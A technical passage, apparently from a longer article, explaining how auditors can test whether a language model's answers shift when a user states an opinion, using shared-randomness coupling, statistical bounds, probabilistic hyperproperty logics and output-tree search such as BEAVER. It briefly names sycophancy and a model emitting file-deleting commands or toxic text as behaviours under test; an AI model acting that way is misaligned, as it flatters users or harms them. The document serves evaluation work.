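| 0.01, −0.48, 0.70 | −0.69, −1.68, −0.90 | −0.91, −1.68, −0.50 | A and C |

In the second draw, the noise favours C enough for it to win under the second prompt, where its probability is 0.3, but not under the first, where its probability is 0.2.

Daliri and colleagues derive the exact chance that the two answers agree:

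Pr[a = b] = Σⱼ 1 / Σᵢ max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ)

The outer sum covers the answers that are possible under both prompts. For the example it is 1/2.5 + 1/3.67 + 1/5 = 0.873, so the answers agree about 87% of the time. The best coupling gives 90% agreement because it changes A directly to C. The Gumbel coupling changes A to B in 2.7% of draws and offsets this by changing B to C equally often.

The formula also gives a guarantee that depends only on the total variation distance. If pⱼ ≤ qⱼ, multiply the top and bottom of term j by pⱼ. The denominator becomes Σᵢ max(pᵢ, qᵢpⱼ/qⱼ), which is at most Σᵢ max(pᵢ, qᵢ). The same step works with p and q exchanged, so each term is at least min(pⱼ, qⱼ) / Σᵢ max(pᵢ, qᵢ). The minimums add up to 1 − TV and the maximums to 1 + TV, which gives

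Pr[a = b] ≥ (1 − TV) / (1 + TV)

For a distance of 0.10, this guarantees at least 82% agreement. With only two possible answers, the Gumbel coupling always achieves the highest possible agreement, 1 − TV.

No method can improve on the guarantee in general if each run ignores the other's distribution. Daliri and colleagues show this with the distributions (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½), which are all at distance ½ from one another. If one answer is drawn from each, the three cannot all be the same, because every possible answer has probability zero under one of the distributions. At most one of the three pairs can therefore agree on any draw, so some pair agrees at most 1/3 of the time, which equals the guarantee of (1 − ½)/(1 + ½). Agreement is usually higher than the guarantee for real next-token distributions. When Daliri and colleagues compared Gemma models with 27 billion and 2 billion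 parameters, Gumbel sampling often came close to the best possible agreement.

With a different sampler, sharing random numbers can produce much less agreement. Some software draws a single number between 0 and 1, adds up the token probabilities in a fixed order and outputs the first token at which the running total exceeds that number. In the multiple-choice example, the two runs agree 80% of the time with this method. But suppose the first prompt makes tokens 1 to 100 equally likely, and the second makes tokens 2 to 101 equally likely. The distance between the two distributions is only 0.01, but the runs never agree, because the second always outputs the token after the first run's choice. With the Gumbel coupling, they agree 98% of the time.

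### An upper limit from counting mismatches

Any valid coupling disagrees at least as often as the total variation distance, so an upper limit on the mismatch rate is also an upper limit on the distance. An auditor can run a prompt pair n times, with fresh noise for each pair of runs, and count how often the answers differ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent trials can stray from its expected value, then gives at 95% confidence

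TV ≤ observed mismatch rate + √(ln 20 / (2n))

With 40 mismatches in 1,000 pairs, the limit is 0.04 + 0.039 = 0.079, or about 8%. An exact binomial calculation, which is tighter when mismatches are rare, gives about 5.2%. With no mismatches, 59 pairs are enough to certify a tolerance of 0.05, because a true mismatch rate above 0.05 would produce 59 matches in a row less than 5% of the time.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible answers, because the auditor records only "same" or "different" for each pair of runs. Without shared randomness, the number of samples needed grows with the number of possible answers. The auditor can also apply an answer map to both texts before comparing them. This never increases the mismatch rate, and the resulting pair of answers is a coupling of the two answer distributions.

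The auditor can also draw 1,000 prompt pairs at random from a log and run each pair once with shared noise. The same calculation then bounds the average distance over pairs drawn from that log, but not the distance for any particular pair.

A high mismatch rate, however, doesn't prove that the distance is large, because the coupling may be poor. Independent draws are also a valid coupling, and in the multiple-choice example they mismatch 65% of the time. This gives an upper limit of 0.65, which is too loose to be useful when the distance is 0.10. For a single token, the Gumbel guarantee also gives a lower limit, because a mismatch rate of m implies a distance of at least m/(2 − m). The Gumbel coupling's mismatch rate of 12.7% in the same example therefore puts the distance between 0.068 and 0.127.

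For a one-token answer, an auditor who can read the logits can calculate the distance directly from the two lists of probabilities, without coupling. Coupling becomes useful when the answer comes at the end of a longer text, for example after written reasoning, and calculating its probability would take too much computation.

### When shared randomness saves samples

Shared randomness can also make it cheaper to estimate a difference in rates, such as the change in the probability of yes. The expected difference is the same however the auditor couples the runs, but the variance is not. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give the relation

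Var(independent) = Var(coupled) + 2 Cov

where Cov is the covariance between the two coupled scores. If the same noise tends to produce a yes in both runs, the covariance is positive and the auditor needs fewer samples for the same precision. When the probabilities of yes are 0.95 and 0.85, Gumbel coupling reduces the variance from 0.175 to 0.09, which roughly halves the number of samples. When they are 0.71 and 0.70, the variance falls from 0.416 to 0.0099, about a fortyfold saving.

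Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the idea by giving different models the same prompt, but the same algebra applies to one model given two prompts. They used several sizes of Meta's open Llama models, along with compressed versions of the 8-billion-parameter one. The models answered each multiple-choice question ten times at temperature 0.7, using questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many school and university subjects. On college computer science questions, estimating the difference in accuracy between the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models to within about 0.034 took 40% fewer samples with coupling. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models and was essentially zero for very different ones, whose scores were almost uncorrelated. Lightly rewording a prompt is probably like comparing similar models, but adding a long argument to it may not be.

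The study also found that coupling can change the result of a comparison as well as the number of samples it requires. In a second experiment, GPT-4o judged which of two models gave the better reply to each of 500 open-ended questions. With independent draws, the original 8-billion-parameter Llama and its 8-bit compressed version tied for first place. With shared noise, only the original came first. More samples would not remove this discrepancy because the chance that one reply beats another, unlike a difference in average scores, depends on how the two replies vary together. The mismatch rate also depends on the coupling. Two auditors who use different couplings can measure different rates on the same model, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without a description of the coupling.

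### Longer replies drift apart

For a reply of many tokens, the auditor draws a new noise vector for each position and uses it in both runs. While the two replies are identical, the next-token distributions differ only because the prompts differ. After the first mismatch, the model continues two different texts. The noise that selects a word at position 50 in one reply may apply to an unrelated part of a sentence in the other, and the runs become nearly independent.

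Suppose the next-token distributions are 0.001 apart at every position. Over 500 tokens, even the best token-by-token coupling diverges in 39% of pairs, and under the Gumbel guarantee up to 63% can diverge. If the diverged runs are effectively independent and each ends in yes 70% of the time, they disagree 42% of the time. The overall mismatch rate is then between 17% and 27%, even though the probability of yes is the same for both prompts.

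The mismatch rate for whole texts can be just as misleading. In the earlier example of 100 independent tokens with probabilities 0.505 and 0.495, the text distributions are about 0.08 apart, but coupling the tokens one at a time produces at least one mismatch in 63% of pairs. Coupling whole texts can lower the mismatch rate to about 0.08, but constructing that coupling requires the probabilities of whole texts.

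Numerical noise also causes mismatches. To measure them, Karvonen and colleagues generated replies of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 prompts with three models. They then recomputed which token the shared seed would select at each position, given the original reply up to that point, so that one mismatch could not cause others. The table shows the share of tokens that matched.

| Model | Same seed, various hardware and software | Different seed |
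|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95% to nearly 100% | 85% |

Most tokens are predictable enough to match without a shared seed, so a match rate of 80% doesn't show that the coupling works. Even at a 99% match rate, only 0.7% of 500-token replies would match completely if mismatches were independent across tokens. An auditor who wants to certify a small distance between text distributions therefore needs to run both prompts on the same hardware and software, preferably with deterministic routines.

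The replay method used by Karvonen and colleagues could also save computation. An auditor with logit access can generate a reply to the first prompt, then give the model the second prompt followed by that reply and check which token the shared noise selects at each position. If every token matches, a full second run would have produced the same text. Otherwise, the auditor generates a new continuation from the first mismatch. Checking an existing text this way is often three to five times faster than generating one.

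### Control over the random numbers

To compare prompts under shared randomness, the tester must control the sampler's random numbers, either through a seed that the provider accepts or by reading the logits and sampling locally. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers accept a seed with each request and use a publicly known noise generator. Without either form of control, an outside tester of a closed model gets independent draws, though the provider could still run coupled tests internally.

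Setting the same seed does not always give two runs the same noise at each position. If the auditor edits a reply at its 20th token and restarts generation with the original seed, the noise meant for the first token is applied to the 21st. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) study what a model would have written if part of its reply had been different. They avoid this misalignment by saving the state of the random number generator at every step, which takes far less memory than saving a noise value for every token in the vocabulary.

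Chatzi and colleagues also note that top-k and top-p sampling can break a property of the Gumbel-max trick called *counterfactual stability*. Under this property, a change in the distribution can replace the chosen token with another only if the other token has become more likely relative to the chosen one. This is why C never changes to A or B in the multiple-choice example. With top-k or top-p sampling, a small change in rank can drop a token from the list, which may cause extra mismatches. The upper limit on total variation still holds, because each run samples correctly from its own shortened list.

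Sometimes the auditor has a reply but no record of the noise that produced it. In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) reconstruct plausible noise for an existing text. For each token in the text, they draw a high enough noise value for that token, then low enough values for the other tokens, that the sampler would choose it. They then reuse the noise with a changed prompt to generate improved versions of student essays that stay close to the originals.

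This method needs two changes before an auditor can use it to bound a distance. McNichols and colleagues simplify the distribution of the winning noise value, and they multiply the noise by an adjustable factor to control how similar the new text is to the old. Either step can alter the distribution of the second reply, and the pair is then no longer a valid coupling. An exact version would draw the winning total, ln p plus noise, from a standard Gumbel distribution and leave the noise unscaled. It would also require that the same model generated the logged reply from the first prompt.

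### Couplings as proofs

A coupling can also prove a bound without any sampling. Gilles Barthe and co-authors developed program logics, including *probabilistic relational Hoare logic*, for reasoning about two programs side by side. Whenever both programs draw a random value, the person writing the proof chooses a coupling of the two draws. If the outputs are then always equal, this proves that the two programs have the same output distribution without calculating it.

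For example, a program might hide a secret digit by adding a uniformly random digit and keeping only the last digit of the sum. To compare the secrets 3 and 7, let r be the random digit in the first run and use the last digit of r + 6 in the second. That digit is also uniformly random. The first run outputs the last digit of 3 + r, and the second outputs the last digit of 7 + r + 6 = 13 + r, which is the same digit. So the output distribution is identical for both secrets.

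The method also works for approximate equality. If the coupled outputs are equal unless some event occurs, the total variation distance between their distributions is at most the probability of that event. Suppose that, after every possible shared prefix, a model's next-token distributions for two prompts are within total variation distance δ. With the best coupling at each token, the runs remain identical for n tokens with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. The distance between the text distributions is therefore at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, and so at most nδ. One can check this argument in a relational logic, but establishing δ requires a bound on the network's calculations for every prefix the model could generate.

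## Logics for properties that relate two random processes

A *temporal logic* is a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. A *model checker* is a program that decides whether a system satisfies a formula. Writing "these two prompts give nearly the same answer distribution" as a formula makes the claim precise, and in principle a model checker can then check it without sampling. But most temporal logics describe one run at a time, so they cannot express an invariance.

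### Properties of a system as a whole

A *trace* is the record of one run. "The program never prints the password" is a property of single traces, because a system satisfies it if every trace does. In 2010 Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider described a wider class called *hyperproperties*. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if its complete set of traces is one of those sets. A limit on mean response time is an example, because a single slow response does not violate it.

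An invariance between two prompts is also a hyperproperty, since a reply to one prompt carries no information about the other. It also has to be stated in terms of probabilities. The softmax function never gives a token zero probability, so without top-k or top-p sampling the model can produce any text after either prompt. The two sets of possible replies are then identical, and only their probabilities can differ. Hyperproperties that constrain such probabilities are called *probabilistic hyperproperties*.

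The idea comes from computer security, where *noninterference* requires that a privileged user's inputs have no effect on what an unprivileged observer sees. *Probabilistic noninterference* extends this to the probabilities of what the observer sees. *HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) gives an example with two program threads that run in random alternation. One counts down from a secret number and then writes 2 to a public variable, while the other only writes 1 to it. Either value can end up there whatever the secret is, but a larger secret delays the first thread and makes a final 2 more likely. An observer who runs the program many times can therefore learn about the secret from how often each value appears. For sycophancy, the user's opinion corresponds to the secret and the model's answer to the public variable.

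PCTL, a standard logic for probabilistic systems, can require that the probability of "yes" after the neutral prompt be at least 0.65. But it compares each probability with a constant, so it cannot require two unknown probabilities to be within 0.05 of each other.

### A language model as a Markov chain

These logics describe *Markov chains*. A Markov chain has a finite set of states, a probability of moving from each state to each other state, and labels that mark facts about the states. The next state depends only on the current one.

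A language model with a limit on output length fits this definition if each state is a prefix, meaning the prompt plus the text generated so far. Each prompt has its own start state, and each token moves the chain to a longer prefix. When the reply ends, the chain stays in its final state, which the answer map labels yes, no or other. The next-token probabilities are assumed to depend only on the prefix, which is only approximately true on a server whose rounding errors depend on traffic.

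Here is a toy chain for the four-day week question, with replies of one or two tokens:

| Next token | After the neutral prompt | After the prompt with an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" first | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| "No" first | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| "Well," first | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| "yes" after "Well," | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| "no" after "Well," | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Each prompt has six states: the start, three one-token texts and two two-token texts. The probability of a yes is 0.55 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.70 for the neutral prompt and 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.60 for the other.

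### HyperPCTL

Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour extended PCTL so that one formula can refer to several starting points. HyperPCTL formulas use four temporal operators: ○ means "at the next step", ◇ means "eventually", □ means "always", and U means "until". A model checker evaluates a formula as follows:

1. Quantifiers such as "for all states s and t" choose starting states. A subscript shows which run a label refers to, so yesₛ means that the run from s is in a state labelled yes.
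2. An independent copy of the chain starts from each chosen state. The expression ℙ(◇yesₛ) is the probability that the copy from s eventually reaches a yes.
3. The formula can add, subtract and multiply these probabilities.
4. It then compares the results with one another or with constants.

In an example from the HyperPCTL paper, one start state reaches a target with probability 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44, and another reaches it with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. The chain therefore satisfies the requirement that the two probabilities be equal, although the two runs take different routes.

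With a tolerance of 0.05, the four-day week requirement is

∀s ∀t: (neutralₛ ∧ opinionₜ) ⇒ −0.05 ≤ ℙ(◇yesₛ) − ℙ(◇yesₜ) ≤ 0.05

The label "neutral" marks only the first prompt's start state, and "opinion" marks only the second's. The quantifiers range over all 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of states, but the condition before the arrow is true for only one pair, so the other 143 satisfy the formula automatically. For the remaining pair, the difference is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, and the toy model fails. To cover a list of questions, we can give each question its own two labels and join the formulas with "and".

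A formula's meaning depends heavily on where the probability operator goes. The formula above subtracts one probability from another. A formula with both runs inside a single operator, such as ℙ(◇(yesₛ ∧ yesₜ)), gives the chance that two independent replies are both yes, which is 0.42 here. A perfectly invariant 70/30 model would fail a requirement that two independent replies agree at least 95% of the time. Since HyperPCTL's copies are always independent, the logic also cannot directly describe two runs that share random numbers. That would require a different chain, whose states are pairs of texts.

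We can also write time limits into the formula. If we replace ◇ with ◇ up to step 50, the formula compares the probabilities that the model has finished a yes reply within 50 tokens. A model could meet the tolerance for its eventual answer but not for its answer within 50 tokens, for example because it hedges for longer when the user disagrees.

HyperPCTL can also state the condition behind the coupling proof described earlier, that the two next-token distributions are within δ after every shared prefix. The formula covers every pair of states that contain different prompts but the same generated text, and bounds the distance between their next-token distributions. Selecting these pairs requires a label for every token at every position. A formula modelled on Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's version of probabilistic noninterference would not work here, because it compares the next steps of two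 independent runs at every moment. In the toy chain, one run may have finished with "Yes" while the other has only reached "Well,", so the requirement fails even when both runs start from the same prompt.

### More than two answers

With more than two answers, a bound on total variation has to cover sets of answers. Suppose the list is yes, no, depends and other. Four answers form 16 sets. The empty set and the full set never change in probability, and a set changes by exactly as much as its complement, so (16 − 2)/2 = 7 conditions remain. They concern these sets:

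- yes
- no
- depends
- other
- yes or no
- yes or depends
- yes or other

For each set E, the answer map adds a label E to the final states whose answer is in E. The condition is then |ℙ(◇Eₛ) − ℙ(◇Eₜ)| ≤ τ. HyperPCTL has no absolute value, but it allows multiplication, so we can require the square of the difference to be at most τ².

The conditions must cover sets of answers as well as the four single answers. If each answer has probability 0.25 under the first prompt, and the probabilities are 0.29, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.21 under the second, each one changes by only 0.04. But the probability of "yes or no" changes by 0.08, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.05. In general, k answers need 2^(k−1) − 1 conditions, which is 511 for ten answers and 524,287 for twenty.

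A ratio bound without slack needs far fewer inequalities, because checking single answers is enough. Ten answers take 20 inequalities, one in each direction for every answer. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour illustrate this with *randomised response*, a way of surveying people about embarrassing behaviour. Each person tosses a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, a second toss decides the answer. Someone who did the embarrassing thing says yes with probability 3/4, and someone who didn't says yes with probability 1/4, so the largest ratio is 3. Adding a slack δ to the bound requires checking sets of answers again.

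*Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (Wang, Nalluri and colleagues, 2019) introduced HyperPCTL*, which can state the total variation bound in a single formula. Its variables stand for random paths through the chain rather than for states. HyperPCTL can only add, subtract and multiply probabilities, but HyperPCTL* allows any elementary function of them, including logarithms, so it can also express a bound on KL divergence. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL* (Das and Prabhakar, 2022) gives a compact form in which a formula lists several probabilities and requires the point with those coordinates to lie inside a region D.

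All paths in HyperPCTL* begin at one start state by default, so the two prompts need a new state in front of them that leads to each with probability ½. For each answer a, let

xₐ = ℙ(○neutral ∧ ◇a) and yₐ = ℙ(○opinion ∧ ◇a)

These are half the probabilities of a under the two prompts, which takes care of the factor of ½ in the definition of total variation. The bound for four answers is then

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄) ∈ D, where D is the set of points with Σₐ |xₐ − yₐ| ≤ τ

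For the toy chain, the sum is |0.35 − 0.30| + |0.15 − 0.20| = 0.10, which is the correct distance. The list has 2k entries for k answers, so the formula grows linearly with the number of answers instead of exponentially. Wang and colleagues developed the logic and methods for checking it by sampling.

Their own noninterference formulas need care when adapted to prompts. They compare the probability of "if the secret is 0, the output is 0" with the probability of "if the secret is 1, the output is 0". An "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so every run with the other secret counts as a success. In the toy chain, these probabilities are 0.50 + 0.35 = 0.85 and 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80, so the actual difference of 0.10 shrinks to 0.05. If 100 equally likely prompts shared the start state, it would shrink to 0.001. The xₐ and yₐ above shrink in the same way, so the region D must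 account for the number of prompts.

HyperPCTL* also lets one temporal operator contain another, as in "the reply eventually gives a warning and after that eventually says yes". This matters less for language models than for most systems, because each state contains the whole text so far. A label can therefore record that the reply says yes after a warning, and plain HyperPCTL can use that label.

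### Conversations with choices

A Markov chain has a probability for every step. In a conversation, however, nobody may know the probabilities of what the user will ask next or which document a search tool will return, and the requirement should hold whatever they are. A *Markov decision process* covers such cases by offering a choice of actions in each state, and the probabilities of the next states depend on the action. A *scheduler* is a rule for choosing the actions. It may use the history of the run and may be random. Fixing the scheduler turns the process into a Markov chain.

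Two groups independently developed logics for this setting in 2020. Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*, introduced Probabilistic Hyper Logic, or PHL, which has variables for schedulers and for the paths that each scheduler allows. One of their examples concerns two robots in a warehouse. For any fixed plan of the first robot, the chance that it reaches its goal must not differ by more than ε between one plan of the second robot and another. A similar formula for a chat model would be

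∀σ ∀σ′: (on all paths of σ and σ′, the questions are the same at every step) ⇒ ℙ(◇yes_σ) − ℙ(◇yes_σ′) ≤ 0.05

Here σ and σ′ are two users who may state different opinions. One inequality is enough because the quantifiers also range over the pair in the opposite order.

This formula constrains the model only if both users follow a fixed script, because its premise compares every path of one user with every path of the other. If a user's second question depends on the model's first reply, the questions differ between paths, so the premise is false and the formula places no limit on the model. Another example from the PHL paper suggests requiring the choices to agree only until the two runs differ in some other observable way. With that premise, the formula covers users who react to replies, provided they react to the same conversation in the same way and don't choose at random.

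Dimitrova and colleagues also give a formula for differential privacy with slack. The formula checks each response separately, so it is weaker than the standard definition unless the labels also cover groups of responses. As with total variation, small excesses on many individual responses can add up.

*Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) instead extends HyperPCTL with quantifiers over schedulers. A formula quantifies first over schedulers, then over starting states, and several states can share a scheduler. For prompt pairs, sharing a scheduler doesn't guarantee the same follow-up questions, because the two conversations have different prompts and so never pass through the same state. The scheduler can therefore select different questions in each. A requirement over all schedulers could then fail because the questions differ, even if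 the user's opinion has no effect on the model's answers. PHL's conditions on paths can rule out such differences.

### Conditioning on what an observer has seen

Noninterference as James Gray originally defined it in the early 1990s is stricter than the comparison of start states. At every step, the secret inputs so far must provide no information about the next public output beyond what the public inputs and outputs already provide. Carelli and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Disintegration Temporal Logic for Probabilistic Hyperproperties*, point out that HyperPCTL and HyperPCTL* can express only the weaker version, in which the output is independent of the initial secret. Their new logic, DTL, published in July 2026, can condition a probability on an observed history. It expresses Gray's requirement as

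ℙ( □( ℙ(○o | [h, l, o]) = ℙ(○o | [l, o]) ) ) = 1

Here h is the secret input, l the public input and o the public output. The square brackets mean "given the history of these labels so far". In a chat, h could be the user's stated opinions, l the questions and o the visible replies. The formula then requires that, with probability 1 and at every step, the opinions make no difference to the next reply, given the questions and replies so far.

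This is useful for models that reason in text the user never sees. The probability given [l, o] averages over all the hidden reasoning that could have led to the same visible conversation. For outputs of bounded length, HyperPCTL could in principle do the same with a separate condition for each possible visible history, but the number of histories grows exponentially with length.

DTL evaluates a single Markov chain, so the user's opinions also need probabilities. These probabilities don't affect a test for exact equality, as long as every case can occur, but they do affect a test with a tolerance. Suppose the probability of yes is 0.70 without an opinion and 0.60 with one. If half of all users state an opinion, the average probability is 0.65, and both groups differ from it by 0.05. If only one user in ten states an opinion, the average is 0.69, so the users who state one differ from it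 by 0.09 and the others by 0.01. An auditor who wants to limit the difference between the two prompts therefore has to convert that limit into a limit on the difference from the average.

DTL can also condition on the complete behaviour of a system's surroundings. Carelli and Finkbeiner give the example of a formula requiring that, with probability at least 0.1, the environment's behaviour makes the system's chance of failure greater than 0.4. The overall failure rate could still be as low as 0.05. If the environment supplies users' messages, the negation of such a formula limits how often users bring conversations in which the model has a high chance of failing. A limit on the average failure rate does not do this.

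### Which formulas a program can check

A problem is *undecidable* if no program can give the correct answer for every input in finite time. Adding schedulers or observed histories makes model checking undecidable in general, but each logic has restrictions that make it decidable.

| Logic | Model checking in general | What makes it decidable |
|---|---|---|
| HyperPCTL on Markov chains | decidable | no restriction needed |
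| HyperPCTL on Markov decision processes | undecidable | schedulers without memory or randomness |
| PHL | undecidable | schedulers without memory or randomness |
| DTL | undecidable | only equalities between conditional probabilities, or only comparisons of them with 0 and 1 |

Checking a fixed HyperPCTL formula on a Markov chain takes time polynomial in the size of the chain. Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour's algorithm tracks the copies of the chain together, one per quantifier, so n quantifiers over S states produce Sⁿ combined states. The formulas for prompt pairs don't need combined states, because each probability in them refers to one run. A program can compute each probability on that prompt's states alone and then subtract the results.

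A scheduler without memory or randomness always takes the same action in the same state, so a finite process has only finitely many such schedulers and a program can try them all. Ábrahám and colleagues prove that, even with only these schedulers, checking a formula with one "there exists a scheduler" quantifier is NP-complete in the size of the process, so no polynomial-time method is known.

The restriction can change the result. In an example from the same paper, action α moves to a goal, action β stays put, and we ask whether any scheduler reaches the goal with probability exactly 0.5. Always choosing α reaches it with probability 1, and always choosing β with probability 0. A scheduler that tosses a coin at every step eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. Only a scheduler with both memory and randomness can achieve exactly 0.5, for example by tossing a coin on the first step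 and choosing β from then on.

For PHL without this restriction, Dimitrova and colleagues offer two partial methods for a fragment of the logic. The first can prove some formulas by replacing the separate schedulers with a single scheduler that has access to all the runs. Since this scheduler has more information, a formula that holds for every choice it could make also holds for separate schedulers. The second method can refute some formulas by limiting each scheduler's memory and searching for a violation. Both methods may be inconclusive for the same formula.

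DTL has two decidable fragments. The one with equalities includes Gray's noninterference, and checking it takes polynomial time in the size of the chain. Neither fragment allows a tolerance on probabilities conditioned on history. This seriously limits their use for language models, since almost every prompt pair would fail a test for exact equality.

The undecidability proofs for PHL and DTL both rely on runs of unlimited length, so they don't apply when a conversation can contain at most a fixed number of tokens. There are then finitely many prefixes and histories, and a program could in principle go through all of them. Schedulers gain nothing from memory, because each state already contains the whole conversation. A user also can't expose a larger difference by picking a strategy at random with the same odds in both conversations, because the result is an average of the differences that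 the fixed strategies produce, and an average can't exceed the largest of them.

### The size of the chain

An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the chain is of little use when the chain is enormous. Suppose top-k sampling keeps 20 tokens at each step and every reply has n tokens. The program has to evaluate the model once for every unfinished prefix, which is (20ⁿ − 1)/19 evaluations per prompt. The times below assume 10,000 evaluations a second.

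| Length of reply | Evaluations per prompt | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1 | instant |
| 5 tokens | 168,421 | 17 seconds |
| 10 tokens | 5.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 years |
| 20 tokens | 5.5 × 10²⁴ | 17 trillion years |

Model checkers often shrink a chain by merging states that behave identically. *Probabilistic bisimulation* requires merged states to have the same labels and the same probability of moving into each group of merged states. For a language model, a checker can merge all finished replies that have the same answer. It can probably almost never merge unfinished prefixes, because every earlier token affects the logits and two different texts rarely lead to exactly the same probabilities. It would also have to evaluate the prefixes before it knew which ones to merge.

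The systems in these papers have far more compact descriptions than a language model. Wang and colleagues tested encryption timing, an anonymous payment protocol, parallel threads and a processor cache, and Das and Prabhakar tested robots moving on a grid. None of the six papers applies its logic to paired prompts of a language model, though such work may exist elsewhere. The formulas transfer easily and define a requirement exactly, so a sampling test and a computation can both be designed to check it. For outputs longer than a few tokens, however, a model checker has to leave most of the tree of possible outputs unexplored and account for the probability of the missing part.

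## Guaranteed bounds from exploring the tree of possible outputs

The probabilities of all the branches add up to 1, so an auditor with logit access can calculate how much probability the unexplored part of the tree holds. This gives a guaranteed bound on the probability of an answer. In the toy chain for the four-day week question, evaluating the model once after the neutral prompt gives "Yes" 0.55, "No" 0.25 and "Well," 0.20. The first two replies end there, but "Well," could still lead to either answer, so the probability of yes is between 0.55 and 0.75. A second evaluation, after "Well,", gives the exact value, 0.70.

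The same calculation works for any model and any answer map. An answer's lower bound is the total probability of the finished texts found so far that map to it. The remaining probability is the *unexplored mass*, and adding all of it to an answer's lower bound gives that answer's upper bound. The methods below differ mainly in which branches they expand and how they treat the others.

### BEAVER

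*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a reply meets a fixed requirement, such as containing no toxic language. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the empty reply, which has probability 1.
2. Among all texts not yet settled, pick the one with the highest probability.
3. If that text is finished, check it against the requirement and add its probability to the total for "meets" or "violates". This doesn't need the model.
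4. If it is unfinished, evaluate the model once and add every possible next token, each of which makes a new unsettled text.
5. Stop when no unsettled text has a probability above a chosen cutoff.

The cutoff, which Wadhwa and colleagues call a tolerance, limits the probability of each unsettled text, but the total probability of these texts can be much larger. In their toy example, a model is asked to list files and responds with a shell command, and the requirement rules out commands such as those that delete files. With a cutoff of 0.08, the algorithm stops after eight evaluations and puts the probability of an acceptable command between 0.58 and 0.91. The gap of 0.33 is the total probability of the unsettled texts, each of which has a probability below 0.08.

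The total can even stay at 1. Suppose each token is one of two equally likely options and no reply ends within ten tokens. With a cutoff of 0.001, the algorithm evaluates the model 1,023 times without completing a reply, so the bounds are still 0 and 1.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one text per evaluation can reach a given cutoff with fewer evaluations than BEAVER. A text is never more probable than its own beginning, so any method has to expand every unfinished text above the cutoff to reach that cutoff. BEAVER expands only these. In their tests, two other orders of expansion needed up to 2.4 times as many evaluations. However, the proof doesn't show that BEAVER leaves the smallest total unexplored mass for a given number of evaluations. If a text with probability 0.3 splits into thousands of continuations and one with probability 0.2 always ends at the next token,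 expanding the less probable text first would settle more mass.

The order of expansion doesn't depend on the requirement, so an auditor can replace the requirement with an answer map and get lower bounds for every answer from a single search.

The table shows results for five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each model continued 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic language, at temperature 1 and for up to 32 tokens. The cutoff was 0.001.

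| Model | Average bounds on the probability of a non-toxic reply | Average unexplored mass |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.684 to 0.908 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.566 to 0.786 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.031 to 0.317 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.004 to 0.394 | 0.390 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.022 to 0.237 | 0.215 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. With 32 prompts running at once, all 300 took less than 25 minutes on one graphics processor, or on two processors for the largest model.

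A simpler method samples complete replies and adds the probability of each distinct reply to the total for replies with the same verdict. These totals also give guaranteed bounds, but every sample requires generating a full reply, and repeated replies don't tighten the bounds. On the toxicity prompts, BEAVER proved a more than 10% chance of a toxic reply for 7.6 times as many prompts as the simpler method, with less than a quarter as many evaluations.

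To save memory, BEAVER keeps at most 500 tokens at each step, and only as many as it needs to cover 99% of the probability. It counts the discarded tokens as unexplored, so the bounds stay valid. Wadhwa and colleagues report that these limits rarely mattered in their experiments. But discarding 1% of the probability at each of 32 steps would leave 27.5% unexplored, so an auditor with a small tolerance on the distance should relax the limits to keep more tokens.

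### Combining the bounds for two prompts

BEAVER deals with one prompt at a time. The extension to a prompt pair is a short derivation from the definition of total variation, and it doesn't come from the BEAVER paper. For each answer, the smaller of P(a) and Q(a) is their average minus half their difference. Over all answers, the averages add up to 1 and the half-differences add up to the total variation distance, so

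TV(P, Q) = 1 − Σₐ min(P(a), Q(a))

Let Lₐ and L′ₐ be the lower bounds for answer a under the two prompts. Replacing the probabilities with their lower bounds can only shrink the sum, so

TV(P, Q) ≤ 1 − Σₐ min(Lₐ, L′ₐ)

Suppose the search gives lower bounds of 0.66 for yes and 0.29 for no after the neutral prompt, and 0.61 and 0.34 after the prompt with an opinion. The smaller bounds are 0.61 for yes and 0.29 for no, which add up to 0.90, so the distance is at most 0.10. It would be exactly 0.10 if all the unexplored replies to the neutral prompt were yes and all those to the other prompt were no.

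The same reasoning with the larger of each pair gives a limit in the other direction:

TV(P, Q) ≥ Σₐ max(Lₐ, L′ₐ) − 1

In the example this is 0.66 + 0.34 − 1 = 0, so the two distributions could be identical. An auditor with a tolerance of 0.05 has to keep exploring before passing or failing this pair. The gap between the two limits equals the sum of the unexplored masses, here 0.05 + 0.05, unless the lower limit is negative and the auditor replaces it with zero.

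The upper limit is never smaller than the unexplored mass of either prompt. To certify a tolerance of 0.05, the auditor therefore has to explore at least 95% of the probability under each prompt, even if the two output distributions are identical. The averages in the BEAVER table fall far short of this, so pairs of prompts like the ones in that table would get an average upper limit of at least 0.215.

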